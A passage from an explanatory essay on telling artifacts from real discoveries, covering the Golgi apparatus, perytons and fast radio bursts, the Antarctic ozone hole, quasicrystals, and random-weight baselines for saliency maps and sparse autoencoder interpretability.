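In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi invented a stain that made whole nerve cells visible. He hardened brain tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaked it in silver nitrate, which filled a few cells with a black deposit. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) reports that the method usually stains only 1 to 5% of the nerve cells, apparently at random, for unknown reasons.

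In 1897 Golgi noticed a fine network inside some of these cells, separate from the nucleus and the outer membrane. The stain did not always show it. His colleague Emilio Veratti found the network in another type of nerve cell, and Golgi eventually got reproducible results with cells from an owl's brain. He announced the "internal reticular apparatus" in Pavia in April 1898.

Golgi's students soon found the apparatus in the adrenal gland, the pancreas, the thyroid and elsewhere. Friedrich Kopsch confirmed it in 1902 with osmium in place of silver. By 1914 Santiago Ramón y Cajal had concluded that all living cells contain it. Cajal was Golgi's great rival, so his support is good evidence against wishful thinking. But all of them were putting metal into dead cells, and if metal tends to settle in a net-like pattern, Cajal would have seen a net even if living cells had none.

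There were other good reasons to doubt that the apparatus was real. Microscopists outside Pavia often could not get the stain to work, and joked that it needed the "water of Pavia". Golgi had also been wrong about a network before, when he mistook the overlapping fibres of different nerve cells in his preparations for one continuous net throughout the brain. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* points out that biologists could not observe the apparatus directly, and that silver and osmium were both known to produce artifacts.

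The dispute was another example of the experimenter's regress. The sceptics suggested that metal was settling on different structures in different kinds of cell, and that one name therefore covered several unrelated things. Natural History's *Scrutinizing the Microcosm* reports that believers replied that the only artifacts were those the sceptics produced by using the stain badly.

Fatty material in a cell can form layered, worm-like shapes called myelin figures. Palade and Claude (1949) argued in *The nature of the Golgi apparatus* that the apparatus was made of such figures, which formed while the microscopist was preparing the cell. The mechanism was real, but their argument relied on a resemblance between the two structures, which could not show whether the structure Golgi stained was there before preparation.

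Microscopists answered this within a few years by examining thin sections of cells. Kondo and Hipkaeo (2025), in *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days*, list several groups that independently used the electron microscope to do this in the early 1950s and found flattened layers of membrane surrounded by small vesicles and larger bubbles. When the microscopists applied the old osmium method, the metal settled in the flattened layers. This structure explained what the light microscopists had been staining, which the theory of scattered deposits could not do.

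Biologists still fixed cells with osmium, a metal, for electron microscopy, and the same kind of preparation was then persuading them that the mesosome, an artifact, was real. In 1955 it was therefore still reasonable to want more evidence for the Golgi apparatus. Some came from comparisons of living and fixed cells, which *Natural History* credited with having "at least partially resolved" the controversy. Later work on what the apparatus does, such as processing the proteins that a cell secretes, left little room for doubt. Palade himself did much of that work and shared a Nobel Prize in 1974. His 1981 review with Marilyn Farquhar, *The Golgi apparatus (complex)*, was subtitled "from artifact to center stage".

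### The Lorimer burst

Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, described a single radio pulse that they had found in six-year-old recordings from the 64-metre Parkes telescope in Australia. The pulse itself lasted less than 5 milliseconds, but it arrived at high frequencies first and swept down to low ones. Free electrons in space cause such a sweep, because they slow low-frequency radio waves more than high-frequency ones. The delay between two frequencies, in gigahertz, is

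$$\Delta t \approx 4.15\ \text{ms} \times \text{DM} \times \left(\frac{1}{\nu_{\text{low}}^2} - \frac{1}{\nu_{\text{high}}^2}\right)$$

where DM, the dispersion measure, is the density of electrons (per cubic centimetre) added up along the path (in parsecs, each about 3.26 light-years). The burst had a dispersion measure of 375, so between 1.5 and 1.2 GHz the delay is

$$4.15 \times 375 \times (0.694 - 0.444) \approx 389\ \text{ms} \approx 0.39\ \text{seconds}$$

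Our galaxy should contribute only about 25 of the 375 in that direction. If electrons between the galaxies supplied all the rest, the source was about 3 billion light-years away. If some of those electrons were in the source's own galaxy, the source was closer, but still far outside our galaxy.

Lorimer and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a transmitter on Earth could imitate this sweep so accurately. They also noticed something odd. The burst was more than 100 times stronger than the weakest they could have detected, yet they found no others. If similar sources are scattered evenly through space, the number brighter than a given strength $S$ is proportional to $S^{-3/2}$, so for every burst 100 times above the threshold there should be about

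$$100^{3/2} = 1{,}000$$

above the threshold itself. Suppose the survey was so lucky that only one in 20 like it would catch a burst this bright. It should still have contained about 50 fainter ones. Lorimer and colleagues had a possible answer, which was that fainter bursts would mostly be farther away and might have dispersion measures above 500, where they had not searched. They also watched the same spot for a total of 90 hours, counting the original observation, and saw no repeat.

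### Perytons and the thirteen beams

Other surveys also failed to find such bursts. Then Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues (2010), in *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*, searched 1,078 hours of old Parkes recordings and found 16 pulses with the same kind of sweep. Their delays across the recorded band clustered around 360 milliseconds, suspiciously close to the Lorimer burst's 355. Matthew Bailes and Fronefield Crawford, two of the Lorimer burst's five discoverers, were among those now casting doubt on it.

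The new pulses clearly came from Earth. The Parkes receiver has 13 beams, each collecting radio waves from a patch of sky about half a degree from the next. A beam's sensitivity falls more than 100-fold a short way outside its patch, so a distant source in front of the telescope can appear at similar strength in three beams at most. The 16 pulses appeared in all 13, and their strength varied by less than a factor of four. They must have leaked in from well to one side of where the telescope was pointing, as a bright lamp just out of a camera's view can haze the whole picture.

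A very powerful distant source could also leak in from the side, so other clues helped to place these pulses nearby. A dish focuses waves sharply only if they come from farther away than roughly

$$\frac{2D^2}{\lambda} = \frac{2 \times 64^2}{0.214} \approx 38{,}000\ \text{metres}$$

where $D$ is the width of the dish and $\lambda$ the wavelength, here for 1.4 GHz. Anything closer than about 38 km is out of focus and spreads over many beams. The pulses also came only in daylight, mostly in the middle of the morning, and some had kinks in the sweep that electrons in space would not produce. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues named them perytons, after a mythical winged elk that casts the shadow of a man, because they did not want the name to imply a cause.

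The pulses flickered in the same way in all 13 beams, and Burke-Spolaor and colleagues mistakenly assumed that this was because the signal had reached the dish by several paths. If so, the source had to be more than 4 km away, which seemed to rule out faulty equipment at the observatory. They considered lightning as an alternative.

They were more careful about the Lorimer burst and called its origin inconclusive. It had appeared clearly in only three beams, at the strengths expected of a source in the direction the telescope was pointing. If it was a peryton, it was the only one the telescope had happened to be pointing at. According to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), some astronomers went further and speculated that all the bursts were artificial, even after more were found at Parkes in 2013.

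*Fast Radio Burst Discovered in the Arecibo Pulsar ALFA Survey* (2014) made this harder to believe by reporting a burst detected at another observatory, the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. The burst appeared in a single beam, and its delay varied with frequency to the power −2.01 ± 0.03, which matches, within the uncertainty, the −2 expected for free electrons.

### The microwave ovens

In December 2014 Parkes installed a monitor that recorded interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope did. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) describes three perytons detected in one week the following January, each of which coincided with strong emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz. Microwave ovens emit in that range, but so do wireless networks and other equipment. The monitor recorded several hundred spikes in that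 range, nearly all without a peryton.

The first attempts to make a peryton with a microwave oven mostly failed. On 27 February, Petroff and colleagues heated mugs of water in three ovens for 10 to 60 seconds. They detected one peryton, but the oven they were testing at the time was in a shielded tower, so the signal apparently came from the staff kitchen's oven, which someone was also using. On 12 March they pointed the telescope where perytons had been most common, ran the ovens again, and detected none.

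On 17 March, the researchers stopped the ovens by opening the door instead of waiting for the timer. The kitchen oven produced three bright perytons exactly when the door opened, with apparent dispersion measures of 410.3, 410.3 and 399.6. Perytons had appeared only about once in 117 hours in the recordings from early 2015, so the timing was not a coincidence. An oven in the visitors' centre produced six more, with values between 190 and 260, which explained why the known perytons fell into two groups. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time.

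It is still unclear why an oven produces a frequency sweep, or why the signal lasts a quarter of a second when the oven's power should die away much faster. Sixteen of the 46 known Parkes perytons also occurred within seven minutes on one day in 1998, many of them 22 seconds apart. That spacing matches the kitchen oven's power cycle at a reduced setting, but the door should have been shut while the oven was cycling. Petroff and colleagues guessed that a piece of foil had been caught in the door, but could not confirm it.

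Once they knew the cause, they could check whether it also explained the Lorimer burst. The burst's dispersion measure fitted the kitchen oven, but the telescope had been pointing almost due south, so the dish blocked the path from the kitchen to the receiver. The path from the visitors' centre was open, but its oven gave the wrong dispersion measure, and the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the centre was closed. The tests that explained the perytons therefore made it much less likely that the Lorimer burst was a peryton.

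The remaining doubt about the class disappeared when the Arecibo source burst again. Astronomers could then observe it with arrays of telescopes, which fix a position far more precisely than a single dish, and they traced it to a distant galaxy. *A decade of fast radio bursts* (2018) cites measurements of that galaxy's redshift, which gives a distance independent of the sweep. In *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (2024), Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, three of the original discoverers, called the cosmological origin of the bursts well established and wrote that about 10% of known sources repeat. The cause of the bursts is still poorly understood.

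### Low ozone over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Halley Bay station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since 1978 but had not announced the decline. According to a popular story, NASA's software had deleted the low values as impossible.

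The satellite software kept ozone readings below 180 Dobson units (300 is typical) but flagged them because nobody had reliably recorded one so low. In 1984 the NASA team noticed a surge of flags in the data for October 1983, concentrated over Antarctica. A ground instrument at the South Pole, the obvious check, had reported about 300 units. That figure later proved to be wrong, but at the time it was a good reason to distrust the satellite. The team had nevertheless decided that the low values were real and had submitted a conference paper by the time the British result appeared.

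Contrary to the legend, the software did not discard the readings, but assumptions about plausible values did slow the discovery. Flagging the readings was a sensible precaution, because the Sun is low over Antarctica in spring and the measurement is difficult. It would have been better to count the flags routinely by place and month, because random errors would not cluster over one continent every October. Because the readings still existed, NASA could go back and map the hole for earlier years.

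### Quasicrystals and Pauling's twins

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman passed a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The beam came out as sharp spots, which indicates well-ordered atoms, but the spots had tenfold symmetry. No crystal with a repeating pattern can produce this. If a rotation by an angle $\theta$ leaves a repeating lattice unchanged, then $2\cos\theta$ has to be a whole number. It is 1 for a sixfold rotation and 0 for a fourfold one, but

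$$2\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.618, \qquad 2\cos 36^\circ \approx 1.618$$

so fivefold and tenfold rotations are impossible.

Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern crystallography, argued in 1985 that Shechtman had been looking at twins, ordinary crystals grown together at fixed angles. This was a good suggestion, because twins can appear to have fivefold symmetry. Small gold particles, for example, often consist of five wedge-shaped crystals around a common edge. Each wedge spans about 70.5 degrees, so the five almost complete a circle.

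But if twinned crystals produced the pattern, with each spot coming from only some of them, an image made with the electrons from one spot should show bright wedges beside dark ones. Shechtman had tried this soon after he first saw the pattern, and found no wedges. Narrowing the beam to a very small area, which should have isolated a single twin, gave the same tenfold pattern. Pauling responded by changing his proposed crystal structure, from one with more than 1,000 atoms in its repeating unit in 1985 to one with 820 in 1987. A large enough unit can put a spot close to almost any measured position, so these fits were weak evidence for his explanation. Better samples of other alloys then gave X-ray patterns too sharp to match his predictions.

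Most crystallographers now accept that these materials, called quasicrystals, are ordered without repeating. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Pauling, who died in 1994, never accepted them.

### What a dismissal has to show

Anyone who dismisses a result as an artifact should name the mechanism, reproduce the result with it, and show that it explains both the case at hand and similar cases. An artifact explanation met this standard for perytons in 2015, except for the 1998 cluster, but none ever met it for the Lorimer burst.

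People most often skip the last step, as Evans and Maunder did with the Martian canals, perhaps because a successful reproduction looks so convincing. Suppose that nearly every real burst has the right sweep, and that astronomers in 2007 expected to see it in one interference signal in 1,000. The sweep then had a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favour of a celestial source. This ratio depends on how often interference has such a sweep, while how common interference is affects the prior odds. If perytons had shown that half of all interference signals have an equally good sweep, the ratio would drop to about 2. The sweep would then be nearly worthless as evidence, but it would still not count against the burst. To argue against the burst, a critic needs evidence that an oven predicts and a galaxy does not, such as an open path from the kitchen.

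A researcher can name the mechanism behind an artifact without having a full physical theory of it. Nobody knows how the ovens produce a sweep, but opening the door makes perytons appear and leaving it shut almost always prevents them. "It's probably the stain" is a much weaker explanation because it doesn't identify which step to change or what result to expect.

Reproducing the result may also take several attempts. If Petroff and colleagues had stopped on 12 March, they would have had what looked like decent evidence that ovens were not the source, even though they had only tested ovens that finished normally. A failed reproduction counts against a mechanism only to the extent that the test included the conditions under which it operates. The same limit applies when critics fail to find a new phenomenon.

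This standard applies to people who say that a result is an artifact, not to those who merely decline to believe it. Readers in 1904 did not have to explain how Blondlot got his photographs before withholding belief in N-rays, and a person who reports something extraordinary must still supply most of the evidence.

### Leaving the question open

Suspending judgment makes sense when an artifact and a real phenomenon predict the data about equally well and someone could do a better test. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues suspended judgment on the Lorimer burst and suggested using several widely separated detectors, which can tell a local signal from one in the sky. Without a proposed test, a question may stay unresolved, as the Golgi dispute did for decades.

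In 1891 or 1892, Cajal treated a rabbit's brain with a mixture containing gold chloride and saw what he later took to be the Golgi apparatus, beautifully stained. He could never repeat the result, so he did not publish it. He came to think he had waited too long, and in his memoirs he blamed his "excessive scrupulousness". He was right not to claim a discovery from one preparation, but he could have published the recipe and a drawing as an unexplained observation, which might have helped someone else find the conditions that made the stain work.

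An anomaly that seems worthless now may become useful when somebody has a new explanation to test. The Lorimer burst sat in an archive for six years, and Petroff and colleagues could test whether microwave ovens had caused it only because the archive recorded the time and where the telescope was pointing. Without those two facts, its dispersion measure would have made it look like a typical signal from the ovens in the staff kitchen.

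Surveys have to discard some data because they can't examine everything. Lorimer and colleagues added up all 96 frequency channels for each millisecond and discarded any total too far from normal, about 5% of the data. Their burst survived because the sweep put it in only one or two channels at a time. They would have discarded an equally strong burst with no sweep, because it would have appeared in all 96 at once. Perytons are even easier to lose, since many searches automatically reject signals that appear in most of the beams. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues found theirs largely because people inspected the candidates by eye. Where storage allows, it is safer to keep suspect values, flag them with a reason, and occasionally check whether the flags form a pattern.

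### The trouble with vindicated cases

The Golgi apparatus, fast radio bursts, the ozone hole and quasicrystals all turned out to be real, which is why they are in this section. Someone who read only about them might conclude that experts are usually wrong when they call something an artifact. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that scientists report 1,000 anomalies, of which 50 are real, and that critics dismiss 900 of the 950 artifacts and 10 of the 50 real phenomena. The critics are wrong in

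$$\frac{10}{910} \approx 1.1\%$$

of their dismissals. But those 10 become famous stories, and few people write about the other 900.

The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because it includes a false dismissal only if somebody later corrected it. If critics wrongly dismissed other real phenomena and nobody went back to them, those would now be counted among the artifacts. The true error rate could therefore be higher than the record suggests, and nobody knows by how much.

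Some scientists were right about one structure and wrong about another. Golgi used the same stain as evidence for two networks and defended both for years against determined opposition. The network inside the cell was real and the one joining all the nerve cells was not, so neither his persistence nor his critics' hostility was a guide to which was real. Palade wrongly dismissed the Golgi apparatus, but a few years later he was right that small dense particles in cells, now called ribosomes, were real. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* notes that he confirmed them with two different fixatives. Biochemists had also found particles of similar size in unfixed cells, which was better evidence than a second fixative.

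To estimate fairly how often dismissals are wrong, researchers would need to list anomalies before anyone knew which were real, such as every unexplained signal that one survey flagged in a given year. They would then have to follow up all of them, including the dull ones.

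## Random baselines for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model with random weights can produce latents that score about as well for interpretability as those from a trained model. This is a null test, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. Commentators soon compared the result to the dead salmon, and some wondered whether SAEs find anything meaningful. The evidence comes from two different baselines, and neither shows that SAEs find nothing meaningful.

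### Saliency maps and randomised weights

The test comes from research on saliency maps, pictures that mark the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. Some maps show the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is similar but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

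In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made new saliency maps at each stage. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so those maps could not be used to find mistakes in what the network had learned.

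"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

For some methods, the result depended on how they compared the maps. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients for progressively stronger versions of the image, a bird's outline was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if they ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. When they included that sign, the correlation between the rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

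An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produced pictures that closely resembled those from guided backpropagation, without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues showed how a random network can also act like an edge detector. If a network slides one small filter across an image, the same units switch on throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is the same everywhere in it. At an edge, different units switch on and the gradient changes. The maps therefore contained real information about the photograph and the network's design, but not about the network's training.

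Later work questioned how much failing the randomisation test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation did as well as ordinary gradients on custom-made tasks, so the result depends partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, 2023) compared randomisation with tests that cover parts of the image and record how the network's output changes. The two kinds of test gave considerably different results, including for guided backpropagation. A method that fails the randomisation test may therefore still mark regions that matter to the trained network.

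### Two things to randomise

Researchers have applied Adebayo's idea to SAEs in two ways. In the random-network baseline, they train a new SAE as usual, but on activations from a language model with random weights. If the new latents score as well as those from the trained network, the score does not depend on what the network learned. In the frozen-random baseline, they keep the trained language model and hold some of the SAE's own parts at or near random values. If this SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, the score does not depend on what those parts would have learned.

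The random-network baseline trains an SAE on a network with random weights, to test whether the results depend on what the network learned. The frozen-random baseline keeps the trained network but freezes SAE weights at random values, which tests whether training those weights matters. Because the baselines test different things, an SAE could tie with one and clearly beat the other.

### Trained and random language models

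In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the random-network baseline on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained their main SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents for every number in the activation and 32 active at a time.

They used three kinds of random network. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix, including the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first vector), with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third used the original Pythia weights from before training. As a control, they took the trained network and replaced each token's vector with new noise every time the token occurred, so two occurrences of "the" got unrelated vectors.

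To score a latent's description, they marked tokens in other examples and had a language model judge from the description whether those tokens had activated the latent. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from the random networks about as well as those from the trained one. In the smallest model, the random networks scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

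Anyone who had used only the control would have taken the scores as excellent evidence of learning. With random weights, each token still enters the network as the same vector every time, but the control removes this consistency. Random layers scramble the vector in much the same way each time, so the word "file" still produces a recognisable pattern. This works without trained embeddings, and scores remained high when the embeddings were random too.

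### What the scores missed

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 16 tokens has an entropy of 4. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth.

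A latent looks like an abstract feature only if it has both high entropy, meaning it activates on a wide spread of tokens, and a description that predicts its activity. High entropy alone is not enough, as the control shows: it had high entropy in every layer because its latents were responding to noise unrelated to the tokens.

The difference in entropy probably explains much of the tie in scores. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to score well on, because "active on this token" describes them simply and accurately. The commenter added that all three random-network latents in Heap and colleagues' appendix were single-token.

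In their discussion, Heap and colleagues also cite a 2023 test of a one-layer language model by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. When the model's weights were random, the Anthropic researchers found many latents that responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of computer code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. They could not make much sense of the latents that responded to more than one token, and concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores separated trained from random networks well in that study, which fits their own results with small models.

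They also cite a study of chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest this is because chess concepts, unlike words, need not be rare. For example, a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, can be useful to know about without being rare. Another likely reason is that a list of moves does not directly give the position of every piece. The network has to compute the positions, so a random network that merely preserves its input will not contain them in a simple form.

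### SAEs with frozen random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues introduced three baselines that restrict either the encoder, which sets the latents' strengths, or the decoder, which holds their directions:

- The frozen decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value while the encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder uses random numbers to determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
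- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

They reported near-ties between the baselines and fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three. The interpretability and editing scores belong to the soft-frozen decoder (the main text gives its interpretability as 0.88), and the probing score belongs to the frozen decoder. The full results for one common type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time, were:

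| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. For probing, Korznikov and colleagues picked the latent that best separated examples with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score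 about 0.5.

A critic of a single measure can fairly choose the baseline that does best on it. If any mostly random SAE matches the trained one, a good score on that measure is not enough to establish what the trained one learned. But these results do not show that a single random SAE can do everything a trained one does.

The interpretability tie is also less surprising than it seems, because the score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version's encoder was trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, whereas the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. The score therefore does fall when the encoder, the part of the SAE it measures, is random.

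The editing results mean little outside layer 12. At layer 19, and in another language model, Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, whether fully trained or frozen. In one Llama comparison, a frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 for probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. If a broken SAE does nearly as well as a working one, a tie between random and learned directions is not informative.

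Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random starting point. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. The lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons does not show that the two performed equally well. For example, the probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692 differ by about 0.03, but scores varied so much between seeds that the gap would have had to be about 0.04 to be significant.

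### How much a direction can learn at a cosine of 0.8

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to the fully trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the three baselines. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. At the limit, the new direction is

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely.

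Suppose the network represents a feature along some direction. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with the feature. If training turns the latent towards the feature as far as the limit allows, the cosine rises to about

$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 1.00 \approx 0.62$$

Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline almost certainly cannot represent a given feature. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions having a cosine of at least 0.8 with the feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation supports their argument if a direction must match the feature exactly, but a latent can be useful without an exact match. Their description of the adjustments as vanishingly small is misleading, because a cosine of 0.62 is about 30 times the typical random value.

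They also tried stricter limits. The following table adds the largest turn and the best cosine with a feature that each limit allows, starting from 0.02:

| Cosine limit | Largest turn | Best cosine with a feature | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.62 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.45 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.33 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
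| 1.00 (frozen) | 0° | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The bottom row differs from the frozen decoder in the earlier table because Korznikov and colleagues sampled its directions uniformly at random, as they did for the soft-frozen decoder. In the earlier table, they sampled random directions to match the overall spread of real activations, which gave the frozen decoder some information about the data.

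Letting the decoder directions turn by at most 18 degrees recovered about 62% of the explained variance lost to freezing and about 75% of the lost editing score. This suggests that small turns account for much of what the decoder learns. Single-latent probing scores did not improve when the directions could move, so single-latent probing seems to be a poor test of the decoder. A harder probing test with five latents separated the SAEs better. The fully trained SAE scored 0.849, the frozen decoder 0.797 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.723.

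### Weak scores, structure in the text or artifacts

These ties may mean that the scores are too weak to detect learning. Suppose 80% of latents that reflect something the network learned get a good interpretability score, but so do 75% of those that would appear without learning. A good score then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. Now suppose 30% of the learned latents combine a good score with a wide spread of tokens, compared with 3% of the others, which gives that combination a ratio of 10. These numbers are invented, but Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that a second measure can reveal a difference that does not show up in the score.

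Another interpretation is that SAEs correctly read sparse structure that is already in the text. Write a token's vector as $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a mostly zero list of strengths, $\mathbf{D}$ contains the directions and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

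The random network's directions differ from the trained network's, but their strengths are the same. An SAE that recovers the random network's directions accurately describes that network's activations.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed several kinds of data through a small random network. The outputs were easier to represent sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were pure noise. A random network may therefore create apparent sparsity as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in language models.

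Whether an SAE latent for "span" in a random network is an artifact depends on the claim being made, as with the sparkles on the kidney scan. The network's activations do distinguish the word "span", but training did not teach the network to represent it. Whether a saliency map that traces the edges of a bird is an artifact also depends on the claim.

Some latents may also be artifacts in a stronger sense, corresponding to nothing the network uses. Heap and colleagues' noise control does not rule this out. It shows that the scoring procedure does not give everything a high score, but the control's activations had no connection to the text, so descriptions based on the text would have failed whatever the SAE had found. The frozen encoder is better evidence for artifacts. Korznikov and colleagues found abstract concepts among its best latents, even though random numbers determined what those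 latents responded to. Similar passages probably produce similar activations, so even an arbitrary direction can pick out a group of passages that a language model can describe.

Most plausibly, the scores are weak and the SAEs trained on random networks mostly found tokens that really were in the input. Some well-described latents in trained networks may still be artifacts, but neither baseline shows which ones or how many. Heap and colleagues write that their result does not imply SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call theirs a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. However, their separate tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, give more direct grounds for concern about SAEs.

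### Choosing and reporting a baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim:

| Claim | Baseline | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The network learned this feature in training | A new SAE trained on a random network | The evidence would look the same without training |
| The SAE learned a useful direction | A frozen decoder | Random directions do as well on this measure |
| The SAE learned when the feature is present | A frozen encoder | Random response patterns do as well on this measure |

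The investigator should give the random network weights of the same magnitude as the trained ones, as Heap and colleagues did, because training can change that magnitude greatly. If the claim is about a later layer, it also makes sense to include a random network that keeps the trained embeddings, so that it lacks only what the later weights learned. The investigator should train the SAE on each network with the same text and settings, and choose a measure that makes sense for both trained and random networks. One standard measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. This measure is useless here because a random network predicts text badly either way.

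An investigator using a frozen-random baseline should first check that the measure depends on the frozen part. They should report how they drew the random directions and, for a soft-frozen decoder, the cosine limit and the best alignment with a feature that the limit allows. They should also check that the baseline trained properly, since almost any SAE would beat the Llama run that explained none of the variance.

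Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as the candidate SAE, with several seeds where possible, and comparing them on each measure. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor. At that rate, training a candidate and three baselines, each with three seeds, would take 144 hours, or six days, on a single processor. The report should give every baseline's score on every measure, and the score for guessing or doing nothing.

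To test a claim about one latent, an investigator needs more than averages and can count how many latents from the random network match both that latent's score and its spread of tokens. If 5 out of 100 do, the best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In an SAE with 73,728 latents, a 5% rate would produce nearly 3,700 false alarms. An investigator who searched the whole SAE for its most impressive latent should therefore search the baseline just as thoroughly and compare the best latent from each.

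If people judge the latents by reading examples, someone else should mix latents from the trained and random networks and hide their source. The Anthropic researchers who found latents from random weights hard to interpret presumably knew where those latents came from. They may well have been right, but a reader who expects nonsense could give up on a meaningful latent too early.

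## Whether SAE features recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and methods

If a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, researchers should be able to find it again. The weakest test is to retrain the SAE with another seed, which changes only its random starting values. A stronger test is to change a setting, such as the number of latents (the dictionary size). The strongest is to use a method that does not share the SAE's assumptions, for example that only a few features are present at a time.

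### Matching latents

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another. To find counterparts, researchers usually calculate the cosine similarity between the latents' directions. They either take the closest direction for each latent or use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They count a pair as the same latent if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

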